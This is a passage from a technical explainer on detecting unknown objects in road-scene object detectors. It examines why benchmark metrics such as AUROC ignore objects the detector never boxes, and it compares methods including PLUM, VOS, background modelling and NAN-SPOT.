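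In another version, Zhang and colleagues added an output called "not known" and trained it on everything outside the known classes, including background. The share of unknown objects given only known labels fell to 0.4%, but the detector found only 0.52% of unknown objects. Another 61.1% had a well-placed box with the right label, but these boxes were dropped because the detector reports only 100 per image. Boxes of empty background ranked higher, with a median "not known" probability of 0.84 against 0.69 for the unknown objects. Zhang and colleagues think background gets a higher probability because unknown objects often resemble a known class. When they ranked the boxes with the lowest "not known" probability first, the same detector found 37.6% of the unknown objects.

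## Why do benchmark scores look good when most unknown objects are ignored?

Researchers usually test a box-based score only on the boxes that a detector reports. If the detector has already dropped a crate or a tyre at one of the steps described above, the test does not count the miss. Benchmark results can therefore look excellent even when the system overlooks nearly every unknown object.

### The standard protocol

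Most published results on scores for detected boxes follow a protocol that Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, introduced together with a training method. The method, virtual outlier synthesis, fits a Gaussian to the features of each known class, draws artificial feature vectors from its sparse outer region, and trains the detector to treat them as unfamiliar. Other researchers have adopted the protocol to test quite different methods. It has five steps:

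1. Train a detector on known data. This is either PASCAL VOC, with 20 classes and 16,551 training images, or BDD100K, with 10 classes and 69,853 training images.
2. Set the confidence threshold using validation images from the same dataset.
3. Run the detector on the known validation images (4,952 for PASCAL VOC, 10,000 for BDD100K) and count every detected box as known.
4. Run it on web photographs from COCO and OpenImages that should contain no known class, and count every detected box as unknown. For PASCAL VOC there are 930 and 1,761 photographs, and for BDD100K there are 1,880 and 1,761.
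5. Compute the score of every box and measure how well it separates the two groups.

A box gets its label from the image it comes from. If the detector reports a pedestrian where a COCO photograph shows a tree trunk, the box counts as unknown, on the reasoning that any detection in a photograph without known objects must be an error.

Two measures summarise the separation. Let x₁ … xₙ be the scores of the n boxes from known images and y₁ … yₘ those of the m boxes from the web photographs, with higher scores for more typical boxes. Square brackets stand for 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. Then, leaving ties aside,

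AUROC = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ [xᵢ > yⱼ],

FPR95 = (1/m) Σⱼ [yⱼ ≥ t],

where t is the limit that 95% of the known boxes reach. A high AUROC and a low FPR95 are good.

Neither formula contains the number of unknown objects in the photographs. An object the detector ignores adds nothing to m and no term to either sum. If a researcher added a thousand photographs of camels and the detector reported nothing in any of them, neither measure would change.

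### A good result with 18 objects found out of 100

Take the earlier example of 100 unknown objects, of which the detector boxes 20 and the monitor flags 18. Suppose the test also has 1,000 known boxes and the limit lets 950 of them pass. Two of the 20 unknown boxes pass, so FPR95 is 10%. If each flagged box scores lower than 990 of the known boxes, and each of the other two scores lower than 500, then

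AUROC = (18 × 990 + 2 × 500) / (20 × 1,000) = 94.1%.

A reader of the results table sees 94.1 and 10, although the system found only 18% of the objects.

Now suppose another detector boxes 60 of the same 100 objects and the monitor flags 48 of them, with the other assumptions unchanged. FPR95 is 12/60 = 20%, and AUROC is (48 × 990 + 12 × 500) / (60 × 1,000) = 89.2%. This system flags 48 objects instead of 18 but scores worse on both measures.

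The measures don't require a box to lie on an unknown object. Montoya and colleagues show a photograph in which the detector missed the camels and wrongly reported a car. Flagging the box around that supposed car counts as a success. A monitor could in principle reach an AUROC of 100% without any box touching an unknown object.

Du and colleagues wanted whatever their detector reports to be a known object. They write in an appendix that generating boxes for unknown objects is "not the focus of this paper". They also note that the number of unknown objects the region proposal network ignores depends heavily on the thresholds for confidence and duplicate removal, so they compare their detector only with an ordinary Faster R-CNN under the same settings. With BDD100K as known data, their detector drew 25% more boxes on unknown data than Faster R-CNN did and rejected 63% more.

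Their training therefore also affected coverage, as a side effect. Montoya and colleagues found a similar modest improvement. The VOS version left 53.7% of the OpenImages photographs and 40.4% of the COCO photographs without any box, down from 59% and 45% with the ordinary BDD100K detector. AUROC does not reflect this improvement, because it does not depend on how many images have a box.

### PLUM and the boxes it scores

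PLUM, the Mahalanobis score of Lee and colleagues, reached an AUROC of 95.1 on the COCO photographs and 97.5 on those from OpenImages, with BDD100K as known data. These were the highest values among the methods they compared, none of which used an external model.

These values are based on 206,339 boxes from the known images, 2,382 from COCO and 1,312 from OpenImages. Based on the image counts that Du and colleagues give, the detector drew about 20.6 boxes per road image, 1.3 per COCO photograph and 0.7 per OpenImages photograph. Some gap is expected because a road image usually contains many cars and signs, but these figures show that the score covered little of the COCO and OpenImages photographs.

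The imbalance also matters to anyone who has to act on the alarms. At the limit that accepts 95% of known boxes, PLUM flags roughly 10,300 known boxes. It also flags about 1,800 COCO boxes or 1,130 OpenImages boxes, so only 15% or 10% of the alarms in the combined test, respectively, concern the web photographs. AUROC compares one known box with one unknown box at a time, so the sizes of the two groups do not affect it.

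One of the two ideas PLUM combines is the ranking by box size and border contact. Lee and colleagues explain the benefit with an example in which half the boxes are small and half are large. Known objects have an average distance of 10 from the class mean in small boxes and 0 in large ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. Unknown objects lie 2 units farther out in both sizes.

A single distance limit that accepts 95% of all known boxes must be about 11.3. It flags 76% of the unknown objects in small boxes, whose distances centre on 12, but almost none in large boxes, whose distances centre on 2, so it catches 38% overall. With separate limits of 11.6 for small boxes and 1.6 for large ones, the monitor catches 64% of the unknown objects in each size. AUROC rises from 71 to 92 with the same features.

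In PLUM, four size levels and the presence or absence of border contact give eight groups. A new box with score S gets the rank

u = (1 + number of reference boxes in its group with score ≤ S) / (n + 1),

where n is now the number of reference boxes in the group. If the new box covers a known object and behaves like the reference boxes, it is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ordering. The chance that u is 0.05 or less is therefore at most 5% in every group. With a single limit for all BDD100K boxes, the false-alarm rate ranged from 0% in one group to 36.6% in another. With PLUM it stayed between 2.6% and 5.8%.

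The other idea concerns which layer the score uses. Lee and colleagues argue that layers built only to recognise known classes need not preserve whatever makes an unknown object different. In Faster R-CNN these layers begin right after the backbone, so PLUM uses the last backbone stage. On BDD100K, the same distance with the same ranking gave an average AUROC of 96.3 at that stage, but only 86.6 in the last hidden layer before the class outputs. On PASCAL VOC the gap was larger, 93.0 against 65.0.

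Ranking changes the score of a box that the detector has already reported, and reading an earlier layer changes the features used to compute that score, so neither idea adds a box.

Methods are also hard to compare. Scores that leave the detector unchanged all run on the same boxes in their table, but methods that retrain it, such as VOS, produce their own boxes and use their own thresholds. A higher AUROC may therefore partly reflect a different selection of objects.

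### Measures that count objects

Researchers in a neighbouring field, open-set object detection, start from the labelled unknown objects instead of the boxes. In the version that Montoya and colleagues use, an object counts as found if a box that the system reports as unknown overlaps it with an IoU above 0.5. Each labelled unknown object is either found (TP), misclassified as a known class (M) or ignored (D). An alarm on a box that matches no labelled unknown object is a false positive (FP).

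Montoya and colleagues report unknown recall, the share of unknown objects found, and unknown precision, the share of alarms that lie on a labelled unknown object. The absolute open-set error is the number of unknown objects reported as a known class. Because this number grows with the size of the dataset, they divide it by the number of labelled unknown objects to get the normalised open-set error.

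In the running example, suppose the monitor also raised 9 alarms on boxes that match no labelled object, and the detector made 200 detections on images without unknown objects.

| Measure | Formula | Example | If every unknown object were ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown recall | TP / (TP + M + D) | 18/100 = 18% | 0%, the worst value |
| Unknown precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 18/27 = 67% | 0% if any alarms remain, otherwise undefined |
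| Absolute open-set error | M | 2 | 0, the best value |
| Normalised open-set error | M / (TP + M + D) | 2/100 = 2% | 0%, the best value |
| Wilderness impact | M / known-image detections | 2/200 = 0.01 | 0, the best value |

The last row is another way to write the wilderness impact that Dhamija and colleagues proposed. If C of K detections are correct and the added images bring M errors, the original precision divided by the new precision, minus 1, is (C/K) / (C/(K + M)) − 1 = M/K, the number of new errors per existing detection. Montoya and colleagues left wilderness impact out of their benchmark because none of their test photographs contains both known and unknown objects.

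They also report average precision for unknown objects, which is the area under the precision-recall curve produced by lowering the alarm limit step by step. Objects without a box keep the curve from reaching full recall, so ignored objects do lower this score.

Anyone who wants to know about coverage needs unknown recall, or a measure that includes it, because the others leave ignored objects out.

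### What FindMeIfYouCan found

Montoya and colleagues cleaned the standard protocol's images before applying these measures to them. They removed images that contained known classes, first by using the labels and then by looking through the rest. For PASCAL VOC, they sorted the remaining images into the near and far groups and added new images to both after checking each by hand.

When BDD100K is the known data, the benchmark excludes only images with people. The remaining photographs are called "farther" because CLIP, a model that represents images as vectors, placed them farther from the driving images than it placed the other photographs from PASCAL VOC. The full benchmark has 7,767 images in six groups.

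They then tested an ordinary Faster R-CNN, its VOS version, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR with a range of scores, setting the threshold for each score so that 95% of known boxes passed. Averaged over the detectors, the systems found about 14% of the unknown objects in the near groups. In the farther groups, they found about 3% with scores that use the class outputs, alone or together with features, and about 9% with scores based on features or hidden layers. The detectors drew no box around most of the objects they missed.

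The averages hide big differences between detectors. The table shows the usual and new measures, all in percentages, for some of the best-performing scores. LaRD is computed from a hidden layer of the detector, and GEN from the class outputs. For Faster R-CNN, each LaRD figure is the best result from three ways of computing the score, so it may slightly overstate LaRD's performance.

| Detector and score | Known data | Unknown photographs | AUROC | FPR95 | Unknown recall | Normalised open-set error | Sum of the last two |
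|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, LaRD | BDD100K | COCO, farther | 96.6 | 15.8 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, LaRD | BDD100K | OpenImages, farther | 97.7 | 8.6 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| RT-DETR, Mahalanobis | BDD100K | COCO, farther | 99.1 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 0.2 | 25.2 |
| RT-DETR, Mahalanobis | BDD100K | OpenImages, farther | 99.7 | 1.1 | 14.9 | 0.0 | 14.9 |
| Faster R-CNN, GEN | PASCAL VOC | COCO, near | 87.4 | 44.8 | 26.1 | 14.3 | 40.4 |
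| Faster R-CNN, GEN | PASCAL VOC | COCO, far | 84.5 | 55.0 | 11.0 | 8.7 | 19.7 |

The system with an AUROC of 97.7 found 3.4% of the unknown objects, while one with 87.4 found 26.1%. The last column explains the difference. Found and misclassified objects both have boxes, so their shares add up to the boxed share, which is the ceiling on unknown recall. For the driving Faster R-CNN, the boxed share was only 4% to 5%, so about 95% of the labelled unknown objects had no box to score.

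On the farther COCO photographs, Montoya and colleagues report both kinds of measure for eleven scores that run on this Faster R-CNN. AUROC ranged from 48.9, no better than guessing, to 96.6. The boxed share stayed between 4.9% and 5.2%, and unknown recall never exceeded 4.2%. Raising AUROC from the bottom of that range to the top therefore added at most about three percentage points of recall.

Replacing the detector had a much larger effect. With a Mahalanobis score on the same photographs, Faster R-CNN had an unknown recall of 3.1% and RT-DETR 25.0%. The gain came mostly from additional boxes. RT-DETR still ignored about three quarters of the unknown objects. Its unknown precision, the share of alarms that lay on a labelled unknown object, was only 33%, and on OpenImages it was 12.4%.

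AUROC also gives a misleading picture of which objects are hard to detect. On the ordinary Faster R-CNN, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of about 60 on the near and far groups and about 89 on the farther ones. These values alone suggest that the strangest objects are the easiest to catch, but the recall figures suggest the opposite, because the detectors mostly fail to put boxes on those objects. The known data and the detector also differ between these results.

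AUROC is still useful. Montoya and colleagues found moderate correlations, between 0.56 and 0.70 in absolute value, between the usual measures and most of the new ones, though unknown precision showed no correlation. AUROC also needs no labels for unknown objects. Unknown recall and precision depend on complete labels, and photographs contain many unlabelled objects. An alarm on an unlabelled vase counts as a false positive, which probably explains part of the low precision. Montoya and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both kinds of measure. AUROC is a reasonable measure of whether a reported box can be trusted, but anyone worried about a tyre in the lane also needs to know how many objects got a box.

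### Known objects in the unknown photographs

The protocol only works if the web photographs contain no known classes. Du and colleagues say they checked this by hand, but Montoya and colleagues later found 106 images with people or parts of people, 142 with dining tables and 4 with other known classes. In the dining-table images, annotators had often labelled the spoons, plates and food but not the table.

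Wu, He and colleagues (2025) estimated how known objects in the test photographs affect the scores in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection*. They ran a detector trained on more than 500 OpenImages categories over the 1,852 OpenImages photographs in their copy of the test set. It found 220 objects of known classes in 104 photographs. These made up 12.75% of the detected objects for PASCAL VOC and 13.77% for BDD100K.

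Known objects in the web photographs, such as cars, make a monitor look worse than it is. Suppose a detector draws 100 boxes on these photographs, and 13 of them cover real cars. The monitor correctly accepts 12 of the cars and wrongly accepts 17 of the other 87 boxes. The protocol counts all 29 as errors and reports an FPR95 of 29%. Without the cars, the rate would be 17/87, or about 20%. Wu and colleagues found that the contaminated images raised FPR95 by 9.85 percentage points for PASCAL VOC and 5.58 for BDD100K.

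The reverse problem is that some known images contain unknown objects that nobody labelled. Wu and colleagues estimate that 16.5% of the BDD100K validation images and 8.7% of the PASCAL VOC ones contain at least one. If the detector reports a camel as a horse in one of these images, the protocol counts the box as known. A good score places that box far from the class means, so the limit that accepts 95% of the known boxes moves outwards and lets more unknown boxes through. Both estimates are approximate because they come from a pretrained detector that makes errors.

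They also suggest correcting for unusual known objects, such as birds with rare shapes or colours, which push the limit outwards too. Removing these outliers from the PASCAL VOC test lowered FPR95 for a nearest-neighbour score from 53.8% to 44.7%. They recommend reporting results with and without outliers. But a car monitor will also meet unusual trucks and pedestrians and has to handle them, so the figure that includes outliers is more relevant.

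Cleaning the data corrects errors in both directions, but only among the boxes the detector draws. The objects it ignores are still left out of the calculation. A corrected FPR95 would probably look even better, but it wouldn't measure how many unknown objects the detector misses.

### Retraining that counts no box as success

To reduce false detections, Wu and colleagues also collected about 2,000 images of objects that resemble known classes but do not belong to them, and trained existing detectors for another 20 epochs with these objects as background. This deliberately uses the same mechanism that turns unlabelled crates into background in ordinary training.

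They tested the retrained detectors on two new sets of 1,000 photographs each, one with objects similar to the known classes and one with clearly different objects or none. Their main measure is the number of detections on these photographs, which they write should ideally be zero. By this measure the retraining worked very well. For a YOLOv10 detector trained on BDD100K, detections fell from 701 to 133 on the similar objects and from 666 to 85 on the different ones. Average precision on known objects fell by about one percentage point in the version they selected.

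The measure counts it as a success when a detector reports nothing on an unknown object, so a detector that reported nothing at all on these photographs would score perfectly. The only safeguard is a separate check on known objects, which a detector can pass while ignoring every unknown one.

When a detector draws fewer boxes, a density score has fewer chances to raise an alarm. Wu and colleagues combined the detectors with a nearest-neighbour score, which allows a rough comparison. On the similar objects, the original YOLOv10 drew 701 boxes, of which the score let 363 pass and flagged 338. The retrained detector drew 133 boxes, of which the score let 80 pass and flagged 53. On the different objects, the number of flagged boxes fell from 295 to 38. After retraining, the system made far fewer confident mistakes, but it also raised about 84% to 87% fewer alarms on unfamiliar photographs.

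How much the vanished boxes matter depends on what they covered. Some covered no object. Using maps of where the network responds most strongly, Wu and colleagues found that many false bird detections came from leafy backgrounds. Losing boxes like these is harmless, and it can prevent needless braking when a detector mistakes a tree for a pedestrian. Other boxes marked real objects. A driving detector reported more than 1,000 pedestrians in a set of horse photographs, and retraining it with only 100 horse images reduced the number to about 300, but any horse that lost its box became an ignored object.

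A detection counts as an error whether it covers a horse or a patch of grass, so a drop in detections after retraining could mean that the detector boxes fewer unknown objects, less background, or both. To find out, someone would have to label the unknown objects and compare the share that gets boxed before and after retraining. Until then, an engineer who relies on a density score to notice obstacles can't tell what the lower count means.

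Wu and colleagues also changed Faster R-CNN so that it discards a region whenever background has the highest probability, even if a known class reaches the threshold. On BDD100K, precision on known objects rose from 0.61 to 0.76 and recall fell from 0.72 to 0.64. The discarded objects were often small, distant or partly hidden. If an unknown object had a probability of 0.55 for background and 0.42 for car, the usual detector would give it a box, and so a density score, but this version would discard it before it could be scored.

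### Web photographs and road scenes

Even the measures that count objects use web photographs. People who photograph a cake or a giraffe usually place it in the middle and fill much of the frame with it, whereas a camera on a car records whatever lies ahead, mostly at a distance. A driving system isn't at fault for ignoring a cake, but unknown recall counts a spoon on a table as much as it would a mattress. Which objects should count on a road is a separate question.

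The two kinds of image also differ in how often boxes touch the image border. Lee and colleagues found that only 2.7% of the boxes that Deformable DETR drew on BDD100K did so, against 31.7% on the COCO photographs and 33.8% on those from OpenImages. A monitor that flagged every box at the border, whatever the object, would have an AUROC of about 65. Partly for this reason, PLUM compares border boxes only with other border boxes. With this detector, that lowered AUROC on BDD100K slightly, from 95.8 to 94.4. The lower figure is fairer because part of the original separation came from how people frame photographs.

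Another check used background boxes, placed at random where the detector had found nothing. A score that measures objects should not separate road images from web photographs on these boxes, so its AUROC should be close to 50. With BDD100K as known data, PLUM stayed within 6 points of 50. SAFE, which trains a small network on selected backbone layers, was more than 43 points away on both sets of photographs. Its published AUROCs of 92.0 and 95.3 may therefore owe much to the difference between road images and web photographs.

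A monitor on the road doesn't have the unusual backgrounds of web photographs to help it. A crate in the lane lies on the same asphalt as the cars in the training images, so a score that responds to unfamiliar surroundings would have less to respond to. A high AUROC on web photographs could therefore overstate how well a score separates obstacles from cars in the same street.

Coverage could be higher or lower on the road than in photographs. Training has taught a driving detector to treat bare asphalt as background, so it may also ignore a small object lying there. But a large, upright obstacle seen from behind in the lane may look enough like a vehicle to get a box, unlike a cake on a plate. Faster R-CNN's boxed share of 4% to 5% is good evidence that a detector trained on driving images can ignore almost everything unfamiliar in a photograph, but it doesn't show how many road obstacles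 the same detector would miss.

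## Does it help to score the boxes the detector would have thrown away?

A monitor that scores only reported boxes can score more objects if the detector reports more boxes. An engineer can lower the confidence threshold from 0.40 to, say, 0.10, or ignore the threshold and compute a density score for every candidate box. Neither change requires retraining, and in Faster R-CNN the extra computation is small because the second stage has already computed a feature vector for every proposal.

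Montoya and colleagues suggested lowering the threshold and suspect that it is the main bottleneck, but they did not test this. Their results offer slight support. RT-DETR, for which they list an inference threshold of 0.25, boxed about 25% of the unknown objects in the farther COCO photographs. The driving Faster R-CNN boxed about 5%, and Lee and colleagues ran theirs at 0.40. But the two detectors distribute their confidence scores differently, so the thresholds may explain only a little of the gap.

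### Which ignored objects come back

A lower threshold helps when a well-placed box exists but no known class scored high enough in it. The crate in the earlier example had a probability of 0.14 for car, so a threshold of 0.10 would keep its box but 0.20 would not. Scoring every candidate box recovers all such objects, however low their class scores. This kind of loss caused more than half of the misses on COCO in tests by Miller and colleagues. If the monitor computes its scores before duplicate removal and any cap on detections, it also recovers boxes lost in those steps.

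If the second stage moves a good proposal off the object, the monitor has to score the proposal instead of the moved box. Lee and colleagues' PLUM score already crops its features from the proposal. The monitor can recover an object whose box ranked too low in the region proposal network (RPN) only if the engineer also keeps more proposals. If no box fits the object at any stage, the monitor has no suitable box to score.

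Many unknown objects reach the proposal stage, at least in photographs. *UADet* (Cheng, Liu and Han, 2024) trained detectors on the 20 PASCAL VOC classes and tested them on images that also contained other COCO classes. OpenDet, a detector built to report unknown objects, found 37.7% of them in the test with 20 unknown classes. The region proposal network of an ordinary Faster R-CNN covered far more. Of the unknown objects it covered, 78.5% had an objectness score between 0.8 and 1.

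The extra boxes may also be harder to judge. On PASCAL VOC with COCO photographs as unknown data, among boxes away from the image border, PLUM had an AUROC of 84.8 on the smallest and 94.2 on those two size levels larger. On BDD100K the gap was under one point, which is encouraging for driving, but all of these boxes had passed the usual confidence threshold.

### An unusual box need not hold an object

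Lee and colleagues treat their score as a statistical test of the hypothesis that a box covers an object of a known class, and they reject the hypothesis when the box's rank is low. For a box the detector reports, rejection is usually taken to mean that the box covers an unknown object. A candidate box on bare asphalt doesn't cover a known object either, so the test correctly rejects the hypothesis, but the alarm is useless because there is no object there.

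The toy example with two features shows how this happens. The strange object at (5, 3) had a squared distance of 17, well above the limit of 5.99. Suppose a patch of bare road activates neither feature and so lies at (0, 0). Its squared distance is 4²/1 + 1²/0.25 = 20 to the car mean at (4, 1) and 65 to the pedestrian mean at (1, 4). Both are greater than 17, so the road looks more unusual than the strange object.

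Where real background lies in feature space depends on the network and the layer. PLUM scales each feature vector to length 1, so a weak response alone cannot put a box far from the class means. Lee and colleagues scored boxes placed on background, but they compared road images with web photographs. An AUROC near 50 in that test means that background gets similar scores in both sets, which could happen whether the monitor flags 2% of it or 90%.

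### Fifty alarms a frame

A monitor that flags 5% of the boxes it scores raises about one alarm a frame on average if it scores only the 20 or so boxes the detector reports. If it scores all 1,000 or so candidate boxes, it raises about 50 a frame, or 500 a second at ten frames a second. With all 163,206 of RetinaNet's anchors, it would raise about 8,160 a frame. These averages hold even though neighbouring boxes tend to raise alarms together.

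But the 5% rate applies only to known objects. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 candidates cover known objects, 800 cover background, and the monitor flags a fraction b of the background boxes. The expected number of alarms is then 0.05 × 200 + 800b.

| Share of background boxes flagged | Expected alarms a frame before merging |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11 |
| 5% | 50 |
| 50% | 410 |
| 95% | 770 |

The true share on road background appears to be unmeasured, so nobody can yet say which row applies.

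An engineer could instead set the limit using all the candidates. PLUM would do this almost automatically, because its reference boxes are whatever the detector reports on training images, without human labels. If the engineer also lowered the confidence threshold for those boxes, most of them would be road, hedges and sky. The monitor would then flag about 5% of all candidates, because the limit is set to do that. But it would flag an unknown object only if the object looked more unusual than 95% of a group made up mostly of background, and few objects would if background lies far from the class means.

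A stricter limit can be too low for any box to reach. Lee and colleagues suggest multiple testing, which corrects for running many tests at once, as a next step for the boxes of one image. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of boxes, which gives a limit of 0.00005 for 1,000 candidates. The lowest rank PLUM can give is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of reference boxes in a group. On BDD100K, its references come from a quarter of 10,000 training images. At 20 boxes an image, that is about 50,000 boxes, or 6,250 in each of the eight groups on average. The lowest possible rank in such a group is about 0.00016, so no box could raise an alarm, however strange. A larger reference set would solve this, but the correction would still control only the errors on known objects.

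Merging overlapping alarms reduces the count. If ten boxes on the same spot always raised alarms together, 50 alarms would become five. But *Beyond Proposals* (2026) reports that existing detectors for unknown objects often call some proposals on an object known and neighbouring ones unknown, because they classify each proposal separately. If a car has ten candidate boxes, each with an independent 5% chance of being flagged, the chance that at least one is flagged is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If any flagged box raised an alarm, the vehicle would stop for many ordinary cars. Requiring a majority of boxes to be flagged would avoid this, but it could miss an obstacle that only one or two boxes fit.

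Overlapping boxes share most of their features, so the real figure is lower than 40%. When Lee and colleagues randomly shifted every box, leaving a mean IoU of 0.64 with the original positions, PLUM lost at most 0.6 points of AUROC. This suggests that the scores are fairly stable, although an average over many boxes can hide changes in individual ones.

The engineer could also require a high objectness score before raising an alarm. *Addressing the Challenges of Open-World Object Detection* (2023) describes the effect of such a threshold in a detector that reports unknown objects. Low thresholds produced many false unknown detections. Raising the threshold reduced them, with smaller gains starting just below 0.7, but also lowered the recall of unknown objects. The final setting was 0.69, which would again discard the crate in the worked example, since its objectness was 0.35.

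If the pattern Cheng and colleagues found in photographs held on roads, most unknown objects with a proposal would pass such a filter, and so would some background. Cheng and colleagues show a proposal on plain grass that earlier training methods would have labelled as an unknown object.

### Teaching the density model about background

If background boxes cause most of the false alarms, the engineer can fit a density to background features as well. The monitor then raises an alarm only when a box is far from both the known classes and the background.

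In the toy example, this means adding a background mean at (0, 0) with the same variances. The bare road now has a squared distance of 0 and raises no alarm. The strange object at (5, 3) has a squared distance of 61 from the background mean, so its score stays at 17 and the monitor still flags it. But the new monitor misses a flat, dark tyre at (1, 0.5). The old monitor flagged the tyre because its squared distance to the car mean is 10. Its squared distance to the background mean is only 1²/1 + 0.5²/0.25 = 2, so the new monitor accepts it as road. The detector ignored the tyre for the same reason, because it looked like background.

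The choice of training data can make this worse. If the engineer treats every proposal without an annotated object as background, the background sample will include any unlabelled crates in the training images, and the background cluster will stretch to cover them. Datasets with a human-assigned label for every pixel, such as road, vegetation or building, largely avoid this problem.

Li and Košecká (2021), in *Uncertainty Aware Proposal Segmentation for Unknown Object Detection*, built an early system on such labels. They took the 1,000 highest-ranked proposals from Mask R-CNN, a version of Faster R-CNN that also outlines objects, which they had trained on the Cityscapes street scenes. For each proposal, a small network turns every pixel into a feature vector g and compares it with learned centres μ for each class c:

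h_c = Σ_k w_{c,k} exp(−‖g − μ_{c,k}‖² / 2σ²), uncertainty = 1 − max_c h_c.

The weights w are learned too, and σ sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance. A pixel close to a centre for road or vegetation is background, and the remaining pixels form a mask of the object. The system then pools the features inside the mask and compares them with centres in the same way to get an uncertainty for the whole object. It drops the proposal if this uncertainty is below 0.3, and otherwise multiplies it by the uncertainty of each pixel. The system therefore raises an alarm only where the pixels don't look like background and the region doesn't look like a known object.

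Li and Košecká tested the system on three sets of images. Lost and Found shows real streets with objects such as cargo boxes and toy cars. Fishyscapes Static consists of Cityscapes images with objects such as animals and aeroplanes pasted in. Road Anomaly has 60 photographs from the internet of animals, rocks, lost tyres and other objects on or near roads. One of their pixel-level measures was FPR95, the share of ordinary pixels flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of unknown-object pixels. Over whole images, FPR95 was 24.9% on Lost and Found, 41.5% on Fishyscapes Static and 37.3% on Road Anomaly.

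They describe these results as on a par with the best competing method, which works without proposals. But their system was clearly behind on Lost and Found and Fishyscapes Static, where that method had an FPR95 of 13.8% and 26.5%, respectively. Their system did better on Road Anomaly, where the other method had an FPR95 of 45.6%.

Even so, the system mistook some background proposals in Road Anomaly for unknown objects. Li and Košecká attribute these errors to surroundings that differ from those in Cityscapes. A background model protects against such errors only on the kinds of background it was trained on, and a driving system will encounter new road surfaces and roadsides.

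The opposite error also occurred in one Lost and Found example, where the network confidently classified an unknown object as ground. To counter this, Li and Košecká trained the network to give no class a high score on pixels at the boundary between an object and its background. They also tried fitting centres to background classes alone and treating everything else as an object. The table gives AUROC and FPR95 in percent, measured only on proposals that overlap an unknown object.

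| Training of the pixel network | Lost and Found | Road Anomaly | Fishyscapes Static |
|---|---|---|---|
| All classes | 90.4 / 30.9 | 74.0 / 48.0 | 81.0 / 44.9 |
| Background classes only | 74.1 / 21.3 | 68.0 / 62.8 | 69.7 / 62.6 |
| All classes, with the boundary rule | 92.1 / 23.4 | 76.2 / 47.3 | 82.8 / 43.0 |

The background-only model was worse almost everywhere, although it had the lowest FPR95 on Lost and Found, where the streets look like those in Cityscapes. The boundary rule improved both measures on all three datasets, but only slightly on two. Li and Košecká think objects pasted into Fishyscapes images blend into the scene and so lie close to background in feature space, which would make them another case of absorption.

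Their comparison of features matters for any density score meant both to separate objects from background and to tell known objects from unknown ones. Features from a segmentation network were better at the first task, with an FPR95 of 30.9% against 37.9% for the detector's features on Lost and Found. The detector's features were far better at the second, with an average precision of 40.5 against 8.7 on the same images. They explain that a detector trains mainly on object pixels, so its features describe background less well. A density score computed from detector features would probably be least reliable on the background boxes that a lower threshold lets in.

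The Lost and Found results also leave out many of the hardest objects. Li and Košecká kept only the 62 of 100 test images whose objects were large enough. In the other 38, the unknown objects were so small that EdgeBoxes, an edge-based proposal method they also used in testing, missed them, so scoring every proposal could not have helped.

### NAN-SPOT: learning which candidates hold an object

NAN-SPOT, the method in *Beyond Known Objects* (Zhang, Lu and Betz, 2026), uses a small classifier instead of fitting a density. The classifier judges which candidate boxes from an ordinary Deformable DETR contain an object of any kind. The detector was already trained on the 80 COCO classes, and its weights stay unchanged.

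One input to the classifier is the negative-aware norm (NAN), which other researchers had developed for image classification. It is computed from the vector z that the detector's last hidden layer produces for a candidate box:

NAN(z) = (Σᵢ |zᵢ|) / (number of entries with zᵢ > 0).

The vectors (1, 1, 1, 1) and (4, 0, 0, 0) both sum to 4, but their norms are 1 and 4. The norm is high when a few units respond strongly and the rest are inactive. A negative entry also raises the norm, because its absolute value adds to the sum but not to the count.

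In image classification, a high norm is a sign of a known class. Zhang and colleagues tested whether, in a detector, it is a sign of an object of any class. They compared the scores of known objects, unknown objects and background, in which they included badly placed boxes and boxes around several objects. They measured the difference between groups with the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average amount the scores in one group would have to shift to match those in another.

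| Score | Background to unknown | Unknown to known | Background to known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest known-class confidence | 0.126 | 0.405 | 0.530 |
| NAN | 0.195 | 0.172 | 0.366 |
| Trained objectness | 0.538 | 0.109 | 0.648 |

Confidence barely separates unknown objects from background, as expected of a detector that has learned to ignore them. The norm does somewhat better, but it is worse than confidence at separating known objects from background. In a photograph of two zebras, the norm's ten highest-scoring boxes included both animals, but also tiny regions and boxes along the image edge. The distances depend on how each score is scaled, so small differences between rows mean little.

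Most of the separation comes from the classifier, which combines the norm with the confidence, the size of the box and two distances from the box to the image edge. Zhang and colleagues tried a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and a small neural network. They trained both on 80% of COCO-OOD, a set of 504 photographs with 1,222 known and 431 unknown objects labelled. They chose a confidence threshold of 0.25 using the remaining 20%. Boxes above the threshold keep their known class, while those below it become unknown objects if their objectness is high and background otherwise.

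NAN-SPOT needs a small number of human-labeled examples of unknown objects, whereas the density scores need only known objects. Training it on top of the existing detector takes about a minute. The four detectors it was compared with took 140 to 476 GPU-hours to train.

The tests used three sets of everyday photographs: COCO-Mixed, COCO-Open, which is COCO-Mixed with more of its unknown objects labelled, and LVIS. The table compares the random-forest version with the best of the four other detectors on each measure. Unknown recall is averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so it is stricter than the recall Montoya and colleagues report.

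| Test set | Unknown recall: NAN-SPOT / best other | Absolute open-set error: NAN-SPOT / best other | Average precision on known classes: NAN-SPOT / best other |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-Mixed | 48.1% / 48.7% | 104 / 326 | 50.5 / 50.5 |
| COCO-Open | 39.2% / 37.6% | 308 / 881 | 49.3 / 49.9 |
| LVIS | 18.1% / 17.7% | 4,640 / 6,348 | 27.1 / 26.7 |

NAN-SPOT finds about as many unknown objects as detectors that needed far more training, and it mistakes far fewer of them for known classes. The absolute open-set error seems to count boxes rather than objects, since another detector scored 4,131 on COCO-Open, which has only 1,853 labelled unknown objects. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low recall on LVIS to that dataset's incomplete labels.

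These results support scoring the boxes that the detector would have thrown away. An ordinary detector does have usable boxes on many unknown objects, and a good ranking can pick them out. The evidence that the norm helps is weaker. Without it, unknown recall on COCO-Open fell only from 39.2% to 37.4%, which is level with the best of the other detectors. Leaving out the confidence lowered recall further, to 34.7%. A classifier trained on a few hundred photographs can therefore reach most of the full method's recall using the confidence and the position of the box.

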